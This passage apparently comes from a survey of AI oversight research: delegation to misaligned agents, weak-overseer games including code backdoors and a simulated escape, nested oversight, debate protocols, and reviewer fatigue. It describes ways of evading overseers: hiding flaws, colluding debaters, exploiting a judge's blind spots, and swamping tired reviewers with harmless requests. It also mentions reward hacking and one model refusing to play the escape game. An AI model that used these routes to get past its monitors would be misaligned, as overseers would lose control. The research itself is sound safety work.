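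Developers can usually revise the agent's objective between rounds, and periodic correction can keep the agent from going far wrong if it comes soon enough. Marklund and colleagues consider continued learning about preferences a promising remedy. The agent could learn from the principal's reactions to what it does, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and pick up what people want from the environment. Whether there would be time for this depends on how suddenly a failure could become irreversible. *But exactly how complex and fragile* treats the possibility of a sudden takeover as perhaps more important than how precisely the AI's values match human ones.

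Developers also usually freeze a model's parameters before they deploy it, after which the model no longer explicitly optimises any objective. Some researchers worry that it may still behave as if it were optimising one. Marklund and colleagues do not determine when such a system is safe.

### Delegating some decisions but not others

The bound is so large because the proxy has to work in a million different situations. If the principal could confine the agent to 100 of them, the minimum would fall to about 400 bits. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without counting bits. In its model, a principal who is unsure of an agent's beliefs and values decides whether to delegate to it, and both maximise expected utility.

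*Universal delegation* means that, whatever the decision, the principal expects to do at least as well by delegating as by choosing any option personally. If the two share values, this requires *total trust*, which means that whenever the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least *t*, the principal also expects it to be at least *t*. If their values may differ, the agent must prefer one act to another whenever the principal would after learning the agent's beliefs and values.

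A bet on rain shows why limited delegation is easier. The bet returns 1 − *x* if it rains and −*x* if it doesn't, and the principal puts the chance of rain at one half. The agent will forecast either 60 or 40 per cent. The principal thinks these forecasts are far too cautious, and believes that rain is certain after the higher one and impossible after the lower one. At *x* = 0.5, the principal therefore expects the agent to take the bet only when it will rain, for an average gain of 0.25, whereas the principal would average zero alone. When *x* is below 0.4 or above 0.6, the agent makes the same choice the principal would. Delegating such a bet therefore never lowers the principal's expected return, even though the two disagree about the odds.

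Suppose the principal may also face a bet at *x* = 0.9, available only after a forecast of 60 per cent. The principal would accept it and gain 0.1 half the time, for an average of 0.05, but the agent would refuse. The proof of the universal result generalises this example. Given any disagreement about two acts, it constructs a decision in which the choice matters only when the agent has those particular beliefs and values, so delegating must lose. In the longer version of the paper, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) list the conditions the proof needs, including a set of possible acts rich enough to contain such combinations. A principal who can rule out these decisions can tolerate more disagreement.

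Herrmann and colleagues also consider *reach*, the range of decisions an agent has access to. In their example, Alice and Bob each face one box at random and may open it or leave it shut. Their beliefs and values are the same, but Bob has access to five boxes and Alice to only three of these. Alice wins 0.67 on average and Bob 1.9, so Alice should delegate to Bob and could pay him up to 1.23. By the paper's own score, Bob's advantage is 1.46, because that score also counts a missed win as a loss, even when leaving the box shut was the right decision. Expected winnings are a safer guide than this score, by which Alice might agree to a fee of 1.40 and be worse off.

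Even a hostile agent can be worth employing if its reach is great enough that its worst option for the principal is better than anything the principal could do alone. But greater reach can also give an agent access to much worse options, so the principal has to estimate which effect is larger. For recurring decisions, the longer paper suggests learning from experience whether delegation is beneficial. In simulations, a standard trial-and-error algorithm tended towards the better choice. As the stakes rise, however, the principal can tolerate fewer errors and so has less chance to learn this way.

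## Weaker overseers and stronger systems in adversarial games

When an agent actively tries to get past its overseer, the overseer's chances depend on the gap in skill between them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes *scalable oversight* as the search for protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. Engels and colleagues wanted to put a failure rate on such protocols, as regulators do for other dangerous technologies. They cite American safety standards of less than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours for aircraft and less than one damaged core per 10,000 years of operation for nuclear reactors.

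The paper estimates a rate by having language models play games against each other. One model is the overseer, called the Guard, and another is the attacker, called Houdini. The attacker wins if it gets past the overseer.

### Ratings for overseers and attackers

Each model gets two Elo ratings in each game, one for each role. If *O* is the overseer's rating and *A* is the attacker's,

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*A* − *O*)/400)).

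Under the Elo formula, an overseer with the same rating as the system wins 50 per cent of the time, and one rated 200 points lower wins 24 per cent of the time. For chess, *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* gives ratings of about 600 for an adult beginner and 3,544 for the engine Stockfish 16. With those ratings, the beginner has about a one in 23 million chance of beating Stockfish.

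Engels and colleagues then ask how these task ratings change with a model's general ability. They measure general ability by the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. If *g* is the general rating, the task rating is

- *E*₁ if *g* is below *g*₁
- *E*₁ + *α*(*g* − *g*₁) if *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂
- *E*₂ if *g* is above *g*₂

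On the lower plateau, the model is not capable enough to play the game, and on the upper one, it already plays as well as the game allows. The slope *α* is the number of task points gained per general point. With a slope of 0.5, an overseer that gains 400 general points gains 200 task points, which raises its chance of beating a previously equal attacker from 50 to 76 per cent. If the overseer reaches its upper plateau first, attackers can keep improving, but a more capable overseer will do no better.

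Engels and colleagues tested this shape on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying "1" and then adding five minus the number the opponent just added, which brings the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings showed both plateaus with a rise between them. At the top, the two roles had different ratings because the game favours the first player. Some of the weaker models did not fit the pattern.

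### Four oversight games

The main experiments used four games:

| Game | Attacker's task | Overseers' ratings | Attackers' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Stay hidden in a group that is trying to identify it | Rise with general ability, more steeply than attackers' | Rise |
| Debate | Argue a side of a question before a judge | Rise | Flat |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a flaw in a working program | Rise slightly | Rise steeply, but from a lower start |
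| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company in a simulated story | Rise | Mostly flat |

In Debate, the overseer is the judge, who wins by choosing the correct side. Engels and colleagues expected debaters' ratings to stay flat as general ability rises, because a more persuasive model argues both sides more persuasively. Judges' ratings rose with general ability on three of the four question sets, but on the fourth, BoolQ, neither judges' nor debaters' ratings rose much. A reader of Engels and colleagues' summary post asked whether debate is therefore limited by how well the judging model resists deception. In the fitted model it is, because only the judge's ability changes the result. Engels and colleagues also assumed that the debaters oppose each other, but two advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

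Backdoor Code has the most worrying slopes because attackers improved faster than overseers did, though even the strongest attackers succeeded only about half the time against the weakest overseers. The trend is somewhat less alarming because attackers improved by producing a working flaw more often, and their working flaws were no more likely to escape notice. The flaws were also simpler than those in real attacks and often obvious to a person.

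In Wargames, another language model narrates the story and decides whether the attacker has escaped. Each pair of models played 50 games. The paper describes the attackers' line as mostly constant, while the summary post describes it as rising more slowly than the overseers'. Changing the rules to reward more capable attackers made little difference to the results. Attackers of all abilities behaved roughly alike, which may be why the stronger ones did not win more often. It is also unclear how much success in a story judged by a language model would carry over to a real escape.

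### Overseeing in steps

*Nested oversight* splits a large gap in ability into several smaller steps. A trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

Let *G* be the gap in general rating between the first overseer and the final system, and let *T* be the final system's lead as an attacker over the first overseer in the game itself. Suppose both lines have a slope of 1. Between an overseer and an attacker of equal general ability, the attacker's lead is then *T* − *G*, which is negative if the game favours overseers. With *n* equal steps, the attacker at each step is also *G*/*n* points ahead in general ability. The chance of overall success is therefore

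[1 + 10^((*T* − *G* + *G*/*n*)/400)]^(−*n*).

For *G* = 800 and *T* = 400, this gives:

| Steps | Attacker's lead at each step | Chance at each step | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | −200 | 76% | 33% |
| 5 | −240 | 80% | 33% |
| 10 | −320 | 86% | 23% |
| 20 | −360 | 89% | 9.3% |

Four steps are best, very slightly ahead of five. Shorter steps make each contest easier for the overseer. But even against an attacker of equal general ability, the overseer's lead is 400 points, which gives it a 91 per cent chance of winning. No step can do better than that, so overall success becomes very unlikely with enough steps.

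One step is best if the game doesn't favour overseers at equal general ability. Each step then succeeds less than half the time, and adding steps lowers the overall chance of success. If *G* and *T* are both 400, the chance of success is 9 per cent with one step, 6 per cent with two and 2 per cent with four.

One step is also best if the gap is small. Two steps give the attackers two chances, so splitting the gap helps only if it cuts the odds of failure at each step by more than half. With slopes of 1, halving the odds requires reducing the gap at each step by about 120 points, so splitting a gap of less than about 241 points doesn't help, however strongly the game favours overseers. For much larger gaps in a game that strongly favours overseers, Engels and colleagues prove that the best number of steps approaches *G* × ln(10)/400, or one step for every 174 points.

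If attackers gain nothing from general ability, nested oversight has no benefit, because the first overseer would face the same odds against the final system as against the first intermediate one, and later steps would only add risk. Yet Engels and colleagues find that the best number of steps in Debate and Wargames increases with the gap, so the lines they used for attackers in those games must rise at least slightly with general ability.

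### Whether the gap can keep growing

Engels and colleagues report that a larger general gap makes oversight easier if the task gap stays the same. In the example above, raising *G* from 800 to 1,600 while keeping *T* at 400 increases the best chance of success from 33 to 97.5 per cent. But this change also makes the early steps easier, because attackers at the first overseer's level must be much weaker than before if the final system has the same task rating at a much higher general rating.

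When a developer faces ever stronger systems in a single game, *T* grows along with *G*. If both slopes are 1 and overseers have a 400-point advantage at equal general ability, the best chance of success is 58 per cent for a gap of 400, 33 per cent for 800 and 11 per cent for 1,600. Each additional 800 points cuts the chance to a third of its previous value.

Different slopes can give a very different result. If the attackers' slope is only 0.5 and overseers again start with a 400-point advantage, that advantage grows with each step. Later steps therefore become almost certain to succeed, and the chance of overall success never falls below about 68 per cent, however large the gap. This calculation assumes that both lines continue for ever, so it fails if overseers reach their upper plateau first. It suggests that a developer should care more about which side improves faster than about which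 side is ahead today.

Backdoor Code has the opposite pattern. Overseers are ahead at low levels of general ability, but attackers improve faster and eventually overtake them. Two steps are therefore best for a middle range of gaps, and one step is best for smaller or larger gaps.

### Estimates for a 400-point gap

With the best number of steps for each game, Engels and colleagues estimate the following success rates when the final system is 400 general points ahead of the first overseer:

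| Game | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's estimated success rate is much higher than those of the other games, but only 1.7 percentage points above the 50 per cent that a judge would get by guessing at random. In their summary post, Engels and colleagues wrote that success in their games falls to almost zero at a gap of around 1,000 points, but in the later version of the paper, success in Debate levels off near 50 per cent.

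They also write that random players almost never win the other games, but this seems wrong for Mafia. The game has five villagers, who are the overseers, and one Mafia player. The Mafia player removes somebody each night, and the group votes to remove somebody each day. Suppose play begins at night and the villagers choose whom to remove by drawing lots. They find the Mafia player on the first day with probability 1/5 and on the second with probability 4/5 × 1/3, for a total of 47 per cent. If play begins during the day, the total is 37.5 per cent. The villagers have a majority on each of these days, so the Mafia player can't stop them from doing this.

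The estimate of 13.5 per cent is far below both figures. Perhaps a much more capable Mafia player would mislead the villagers into doing worse than chance. But the Elo formula sets no minimum above zero, so it can also predict a success rate lower than the overseers could guarantee without any skill.

All four estimates for a 400-point gap are extrapolations, because the tested models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377. Over a gap that large, small errors in the slopes matter a lot. If the attackers' true slope is 1 and the fitted slope is 0.5, the attacker is 200 task points stronger than predicted. The overseer would then have a 24 per cent chance of winning a single contest that was predicted to be even.

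Models this close together also could not have tested nested oversight well, because with slopes of 1, splitting a gap of 274 points into two steps reduces failures by at most 9 per cent.

### What the games leave out

The experiments tested only single steps of oversight. In the theory of nested oversight, the system that loses a contest becomes the next trusted overseer. But identifying the Mafia player doesn't make that player trustworthy, and somebody who finds a hidden flaw in a program still has to work out how to stop the system from adding others. A chain of overseers needs a way to use detection to make the next system trustworthy, and the success rates in these games don't measure how well that would work.

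The calculation also treats the steps as independent, which can make it too pessimistic. In the four-step example, each step succeeds 76 per cent of the time, so independence gives the whole chain a 33 per cent chance of success. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, perhaps because every overseer had the same blind spot, that chance would be 76 per cent. The assumption can also be too optimistic, since a subtle fault that survives one step may make the next overseer less reliable than its rating suggests. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence could either compound errors or reduce them.

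The attackers were ordinary models instructed to deceive, so the results may understate what a model trained to deceive could do. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play Wargames. Training attackers across the full range of models would have been infeasible because many were proprietary. However, the overseers had no training for their role either. Training both sides could raise or lower the slopes, and the results for untrained models aren't enough to tell which.

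Chatbot Arena ratings are a convenient measure of general ability, but they partly measure how much people like a model's answers. Engels and colleagues suggest this may explain some of the irregular results in the counting game. Random error in the Arena ratings would also tend to make the fitted lines flatter than the true ones, for both overseers and attackers. This is a bigger problem for predictions far outside the tested range than for judging which line is steeper.

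Elo ratings are limited here because they give each model a single rating per role, which implies that an overseer that does better than another against one attacker will do better against all of them. Real overseers may be good at noticing one kind of deception and poor at noticing another, and a capable attacker would look for the kind they miss.

### The Compton constant and the half-life of control

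Engels and colleagues propose the name *Compton constant* for the probability that a powerful AI system escapes human control. The name refers to a story about the physicist Arthur Compton, who supposedly supported the first nuclear test in 1945 because he and his colleagues had estimated the chance of igniting the atmosphere at less than 3 in 100,000, but dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology news site, gives the estimate as slightly less than one in 3 million, about 90 times lower.

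If developers repeat the process with new systems, the risk accumulates. Let *p* be the probability of failure on each attempt, let *τ* be the time between attempts, and suppose that any failure means permanent loss of control. The chance of still being in control after time *t* is (1 − *p*)^(*t*/*τ*). The *half-life* of control, the time at which that chance reaches one half, is

*τ* × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − *p*).

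The half-life is about 6.6 intervals at a 10 per cent risk of failure per attempt, and 69 intervals at 1 per cent. If AI developers made one attempt a year and met the reactor standard of one failure in 10,000, the half-life would be about 6,900 years. Making attempts half as often doubles the half-life, and halving a small risk has roughly the same effect. This is why Engels and colleagues argue that the frequency of attempts deserves as much attention as the risk of each one.

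The formula treats *p* as known and constant. If the risk per attempt is unknown but equally likely to be 1 per cent or 19 per cent, the average is still 10 per cent, but the half-life rises from 6.6 to about 10.8 intervals, because each attempt survived is evidence that the risk is the lower one. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves with every attempt, the chance of never losing control is about 81 per cent. If AI systems become more capable relative to their overseers, the risk will rise and the half-life will be shorter than the formula implies.

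The main difficulty is estimating *p*. Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the paper, has said that his own calculations give a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, according to News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. That is close to the failure rates for Backdoor Code and Wargames at a 400-point gap, but the paper doesn't present those rates as estimates of the real risk. It says that researchers would first have to apply the method to more realistic settings, such as the training and monitoring that developers actually use. Other people's estimates offer little guidance because they vary so widely. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* notes that people in AI safety put the probability of an AI takeover anywhere from under 1 per cent to over 99 per cent. At one attempt a year, a constant risk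 of 1 per cent would give a half-life of 69 years, and a constant risk of 99 per cent about eight weeks.

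## What a limited judge can verify by hearing two sides

Elo ratings show how often a weaker overseer wins, but they don't explain how it could check work that it couldn't do itself. Complexity theory offers an explanation, starting from the fact that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, finding a factor of 8,051 by trying each prime in turn takes 23 attempts, ending at 83, while checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

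An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The class *P* contains the yes-or-no questions that such an algorithm can answer, and *NP* contains those for which such an algorithm can check evidence for a "yes". In an example from *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), an AI system shows that a logical formula can be true by supplying values that make it true.

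Many answers come with no short piece of evidence that they are correct. For example, if an AI system reports how many primes there are below some enormous number, a person has no obvious way to check the total except to count them again.

### Narrowing a claim to one step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having a second agent look for flaws in what the first one says. The two agents play a zero-sum game in which they answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a judge decides which of them wins.

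Counting primes is one example. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She has to say how many are in each half, and Bob picks a half to dispute. They repeat this with that half until one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13 to 16 |
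| 13 to 16 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge checks that Alice's counts add up and that 15 isn't prime, so Bob wins. Alice could have put her extra prime elsewhere, but the count for at least one half would still have been wrong. If she had told the truth, every count would have been right and Bob would have had no winning choice. For the numbers up to 2²⁰⁰, the debate takes 200 rounds, and the judge does 200 additions and tests one number for primality.

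The general result has the same structure. Let *H* be the judge's polynomial-time algorithm and *q* the question. If only Alice speaks, she wins when some statement *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) accept, which covers NP. If Bob can reply, Alice needs a statement that survives every reply *y*:

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*).

Each further statement adds another "there exists" or "for all". Theorem 1 states that if the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play decides every question in *PSPACE*. These are the questions an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof uses a standard theorem that every such question can be written as an alternating formula of this kind. The debaters then take turns choosing values for the formula's variables. Most theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody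 has proved it.

### Limiting the honest side's work

Theorem 1 puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. In the debate about primes up to 2²⁰⁰, a dishonest Alice can make up a number, but an honest Bob has to know which of her counts is wrong. The best counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 2¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10³⁰) steps.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomial time, even if the dishonest side has unlimited time. The paper models the task as instructions that take *T* steps to carry out. Some steps require human judgement, which the agents can predict but the judge has to get from real people.

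In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out a record of all *T* steps, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest Bob can carry out the instructions himself and compare his results with Alice's record, which takes work proportional to *T* log *T*. The number of human judgements stays constant however large *T* is, so for a long legal contract, people would have to rate only a few sentences.

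This version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. When they don't, Alice instead states the probability of each answer. In one of the paper's examples, she reviews research on caffeine and learning, and excludes a study because she thinks three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who find one is close enough to three quarters.

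How close Alice's figure must be to the sample's depends on a number *K*. Shifting the probability of every human answer by at most some small amount can shift the probability of the final answer by up to *K* times that amount. The number of judgements needed grows with *K*², so it is constant if *K* is. With the published constants and *K* = 1, the two figures must be within 1/600 of each other, and settling one dispute takes about 20 million judgements. A tighter analysis might show that far fewer are enough, but even an opinion poll with a margin of error of 1/600 would need hundreds of thousands of answers.

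Another limitation is that Alice must write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. The prime-counting debate avoided this by expanding only the disputed part.

### Obfuscated arguments

If the debaters expand only part of an argument, an honest debater needs to know which part contains the flaw. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when people debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this an *obfuscated argument*.

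They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors, and nobody has published a way to find them in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater who claims it is prime can pick some number *X* and argue that there is no factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these statements must be false, but if an honest debater could always tell which one, they could factor RSA-2048.

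The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct, and the judge may not be able to tell the two cases apart. If one step in a million is wrong, checking a step at random will almost never find it. Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example itself would cause trouble, because the judge could learn that factoring is hard, but the physics arguments had no such obvious warning sign.

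They conclude that judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough for the debaters to search for flaws, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't matter. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, this shrinks the class of questions judges can verify from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that can use random numbers.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

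Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Each round has three steps:

1. Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into *q* subclaims.
2. Bob, the *estimator*, states how likely the subclaims are to be true, individually and in combination.
3. Alice picks one subclaim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and splits it in the next round.

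Alice gains points when Bob's new estimates differ from his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses points when they differ in the other direction. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is 90 per cent likely to be true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, he is off by about one percentage point. She therefore gains very little from hiding the flaw.

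But a dishonest Bob could use the same trick against a correct argument. If all ten subclaims are true and the main claim needs every one of them, he can deny the main claim while being only ten percentage points off on each subclaim. To prevent this, the protocol requires honest arguments to be *ρ-stable*, meaning that if the probability of judging each subclaim wrongly is at most *ε*, the probability that the conclusion is wrong is at most *ρε*.

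When a claim needs all ten subclaims to be true, *ρ* is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast such delicate arguments with a claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. If two thirds of the studies find it effective, a quarter of those positive results would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. *ρ* is therefore 4, however many studies there are, and Bob can't deny the conclusion without assigning at least a 25 per cent chance of error to some of the positive results.

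The paper's Theorem 6.1 guarantees that an honest Alice comes out ahead if her argument is stable and she can answer every subclaim in it. An honest Bob can avoid losing to a dishonest Alice even when her argument is unstable. The protocol therefore errs towards rejecting true claims. These may include mathematical proofs, since one bad step can ruin a proof, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking proofs by computer instead. Their July 2026 version corrects an error in the theorem's earlier definition of stability.

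The paper says that Bob needs "computational effort comparable" to Alice's, but this holds only in a theoretical sense. The bound on Bob's size includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. With 20 subclaims, that factor alone is about 10¹⁸, while a complete argument five levels deep has only 3.2 million steps at the bottom. Each extra level multiplies the length of the complete argument by *q* and the bound on Bob by at least about *ρ*², so the bound can show a saving on long arguments only if *ρ*² is less than *q*. A real Bob might need much less computation than the bound allows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

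### From optimal play to real agents and judges

The proof also doesn't provide a way to train Bob, because it constructs him with an algorithm that needs the correct answers. It shows only that a suitable Bob exists. A second theorem states that Alice will answer nearly all questions correctly at any equilibrium in which she commits to a strategy and Bob then responds as well as he can. It assumes that she nearly always has a stable argument and can answer its subclaims. Training still has to reach such an equilibrium, and Irving and colleagues worried that it might cycle instead. Both agents could learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies, after which one could start lying again and win.

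The judge may make mistakes too. A majority vote can correct random ones. If eleven independent judgements are each right 80 per cent of the time, their majority is right 99 per cent of the time. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because a debater can exploit them every time. A judge who thinks that 51 is prime is wrong about fewer than 2 per cent of the numbers up to 64. But Alice can claim that there are 19 primes up to 64 instead of 18 and put the extra one at 51. Whenever this question is debated, the dispute will end at 51 and she will win. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate could work with a judge who is wrong about some fixed set of questions.

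Every version of debate also needs an opponent who wants to win. Irving and colleagues made the game zero-sum because agents rewarded for appearing honest together could agree on the same lie. Zero-sum rewards remove the incentive to collude within the game, but agents that care about something outside it may still have a reason to collude. They also noted that an agent able to tamper with the debate software could let both sides win. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies single-agent protocols, which would not need an opponent.

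### Whether debate makes judges more accurate

Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a neural network, saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4 per cent of digits correctly. When an honest and a dishonest debater each named a digit and took turns choosing pixels, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time. Part of this gain probably came from the judge choosing between only two digits. When it still chose among all ten, it was right 74.4 per cent of the time.

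Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the judge's accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. A judge who believed everything Claude 3.5 Sonnet said would have been right over 90 per cent of the time on their sample, because the model usually chose to argue for the correct answer. But an agent arguing for the wrong answer would have convinced that judge just as easily. Their measure, the *agent score difference*, is how much higher an agent scores when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for the false one. It is zero for a judge who believes everything. The score is the natural log of the probability the judge gives the agent's answer after hearing the argument, so if the judge gives the true answer 0.8 when the agent argues for it and the false answer 0.6 when the agent argues for that, the difference is ln 0.8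 − ln 0.6, or 0.29.

One experiment compared four kinds of oversight on 100 grade-school maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The agents were stronger models in five setups, two of which included a calculator. Debate gave the largest score difference. *Consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single agent, did worse than letting the judge answer alone. More rounds of debate made no clear difference, perhaps because the problems were simple.

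Sudhir and colleagues also report that debate favoured the truth more when the debaters were more persuasive. This would be encouraging, especially since debaters' Elo ratings in Engels and colleagues' games hardly rose with general ability, but the correlation may come partly from how the two measures are defined. When two copies of a model debate simultaneously, both measures depend only on how much probability the judge gives the right answer. If agents mostly argue for whichever side earns more reward and the judge is usually right, a more accurate judge raises both. The liars were also ordinary models that followed an instruction to lie.

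More recent experiments suggest that the judge matters at least as much as the debaters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved coding or logic problems, another criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate improved a balanced measure of the judge's accuracy by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings, compared with hearing only the solver, though one of these gains fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt. Debate made no significant difference in the other two pairings.

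In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts from one of the failed pairings and found that the judge had done its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of those reached without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent of those reached with one. A single criticism produced nearly all of the benefit, and rebuttals added no measurable improvement. The experiment therefore supports asking for a second opinion, but it doesn't test the long chains of argument that make debate powerful in theory.

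Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. About half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy did not improve it. These percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 judges. If 92 people answered by flipping coins, they would get at least 53 answers right about 9 per cent of the time. The study is therefore better evidence that debate corrects mistaken beliefs than that it makes people reliable judges.

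Debate had mixed effects on AI judges' accuracy. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though not significantly. Human accuracy was highest, at 65.3 per cent, when several people's votes were combined and weighted by confidence. None of the methods tried for combining AI judges' answers significantly improved the group's accuracy. On panels of similar AI judges, those in the minority were more likely to abandon a correct answer than to correct a wrong one.

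Developers have also begun to train models through debate. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 experiment in which debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback. In another 2026 experiment, training against a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

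## Human review time as a limited resource

The debate protocols require few human judgements, but they don't account for judgements becoming less reliable over the day. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions for hours may well pay less attention to each new request. Turan models how this affects safety when a coding agent's riskier actions require a person's approval.

### A reviewer who gets tired

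In the model, a *guard* made of fixed rules and a language model gives every proposed action a risk score. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the guard escalates the rest to the reviewer. The reviewer catches a dangerous action in position *ℓ* of the queue with probability

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)).

The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first *C* requests. After that, each further review lowers the probability of catching one by two percentage points, until it reaches 20 per cent. If *C* is 25, the probability is 50 per cent at the 50th request and 20 per cent from the 65th on.

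Suppose the guard escalates 40 actions, 20 of them harmful, in random order. The reviewer's average reliability is 94 per cent, so they catch 18.8 harmful actions. The developer then lowers the threshold, which adds 40 more alerts, only two of them harmful, mixed in with the others. Average reliability over all 80 alerts falls to 64.5 per cent, and the reviewer catches 14.2 of the 22 harmful actions. At the old threshold, the two extra harmful actions would have run without review, but a total of 3.2 harmful actions would have got through instead of 7.8. Reviewing the extra alerts would increase the number caught only if at least ten of them were harmful.

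The effect of the extra alerts depends on the order of the queue. If they all came after the original 40, the reviewer would read those 40 as carefully as before and catch 19.5 harmful actions in total. A developer could therefore avoid the damage by putting the riskiest requests first, but only if requests can wait. An agent in the middle of a task usually needs an answer before it can continue. Adding a second reviewer also helps, since two people who each took half of the mixed queue would catch 20.7 harmful actions between them.

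Turan tested the model on 125 hand-labelled actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. The labels mark 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. If the reviewer never tires, and running an action that should be blocked is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to escalate almost everything. With a reviewer who tires, the safest policy escalates less:

| Reviews before fatigue (*C*) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
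|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Much still gets through at the safest escalation share because the guard judges these cases poorly. More escalation can be worse because of the assumed fatigue curve, and Turan presents this result as a reason to study real reviewers. No people took part. The three reviewers whose labels Turan compared were language models playing different characters, and they agreed only moderately about what was risky. The pragmatic character labelled 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe. The fatigue formula also overestimates people in one respect, since real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh.

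An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. If *C* is 25 and the guard escalates 88 per cent of harmless actions, an attacker who sends 50 harmless requests has a 40 per cent chance of success. If the guard escalates 26 per cent, the chance stays at zero until the attacker sends about 100. With about 250, the attack succeeds 80 per cent of the time against either guard.

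### Letting the agent decide when to ask

An agent that can predict when it is likely to be wrong could save its reviewer a lot of effort. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model an agent that chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while a human simultaneously chooses whether to trust it or check. The human can change or stop an action only if the agent asks and the human checks.

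In their experiments, asking and checking each cost 0.1 in one setting, and an unsafe action cost 50. Suppose an action has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe and a check always prevents the harm. If the agent and the human share the same reward, each of them expects:

| | Human trusts | Human checks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | −5.0 | −5.1 |
| Agent asks | −5.1 | −0.2 |

Overman and Bayati's main theorem gives two conditions under which an agent that gains from more autonomy cannot harm the human. The first is that the interaction is a *Markov potential game*, which means that each side's value splits into two parts:

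- agent's value = *Φ* + a term that depends only on the human's policy
- human's value = *Φ* + a term that depends only on the agent's policy

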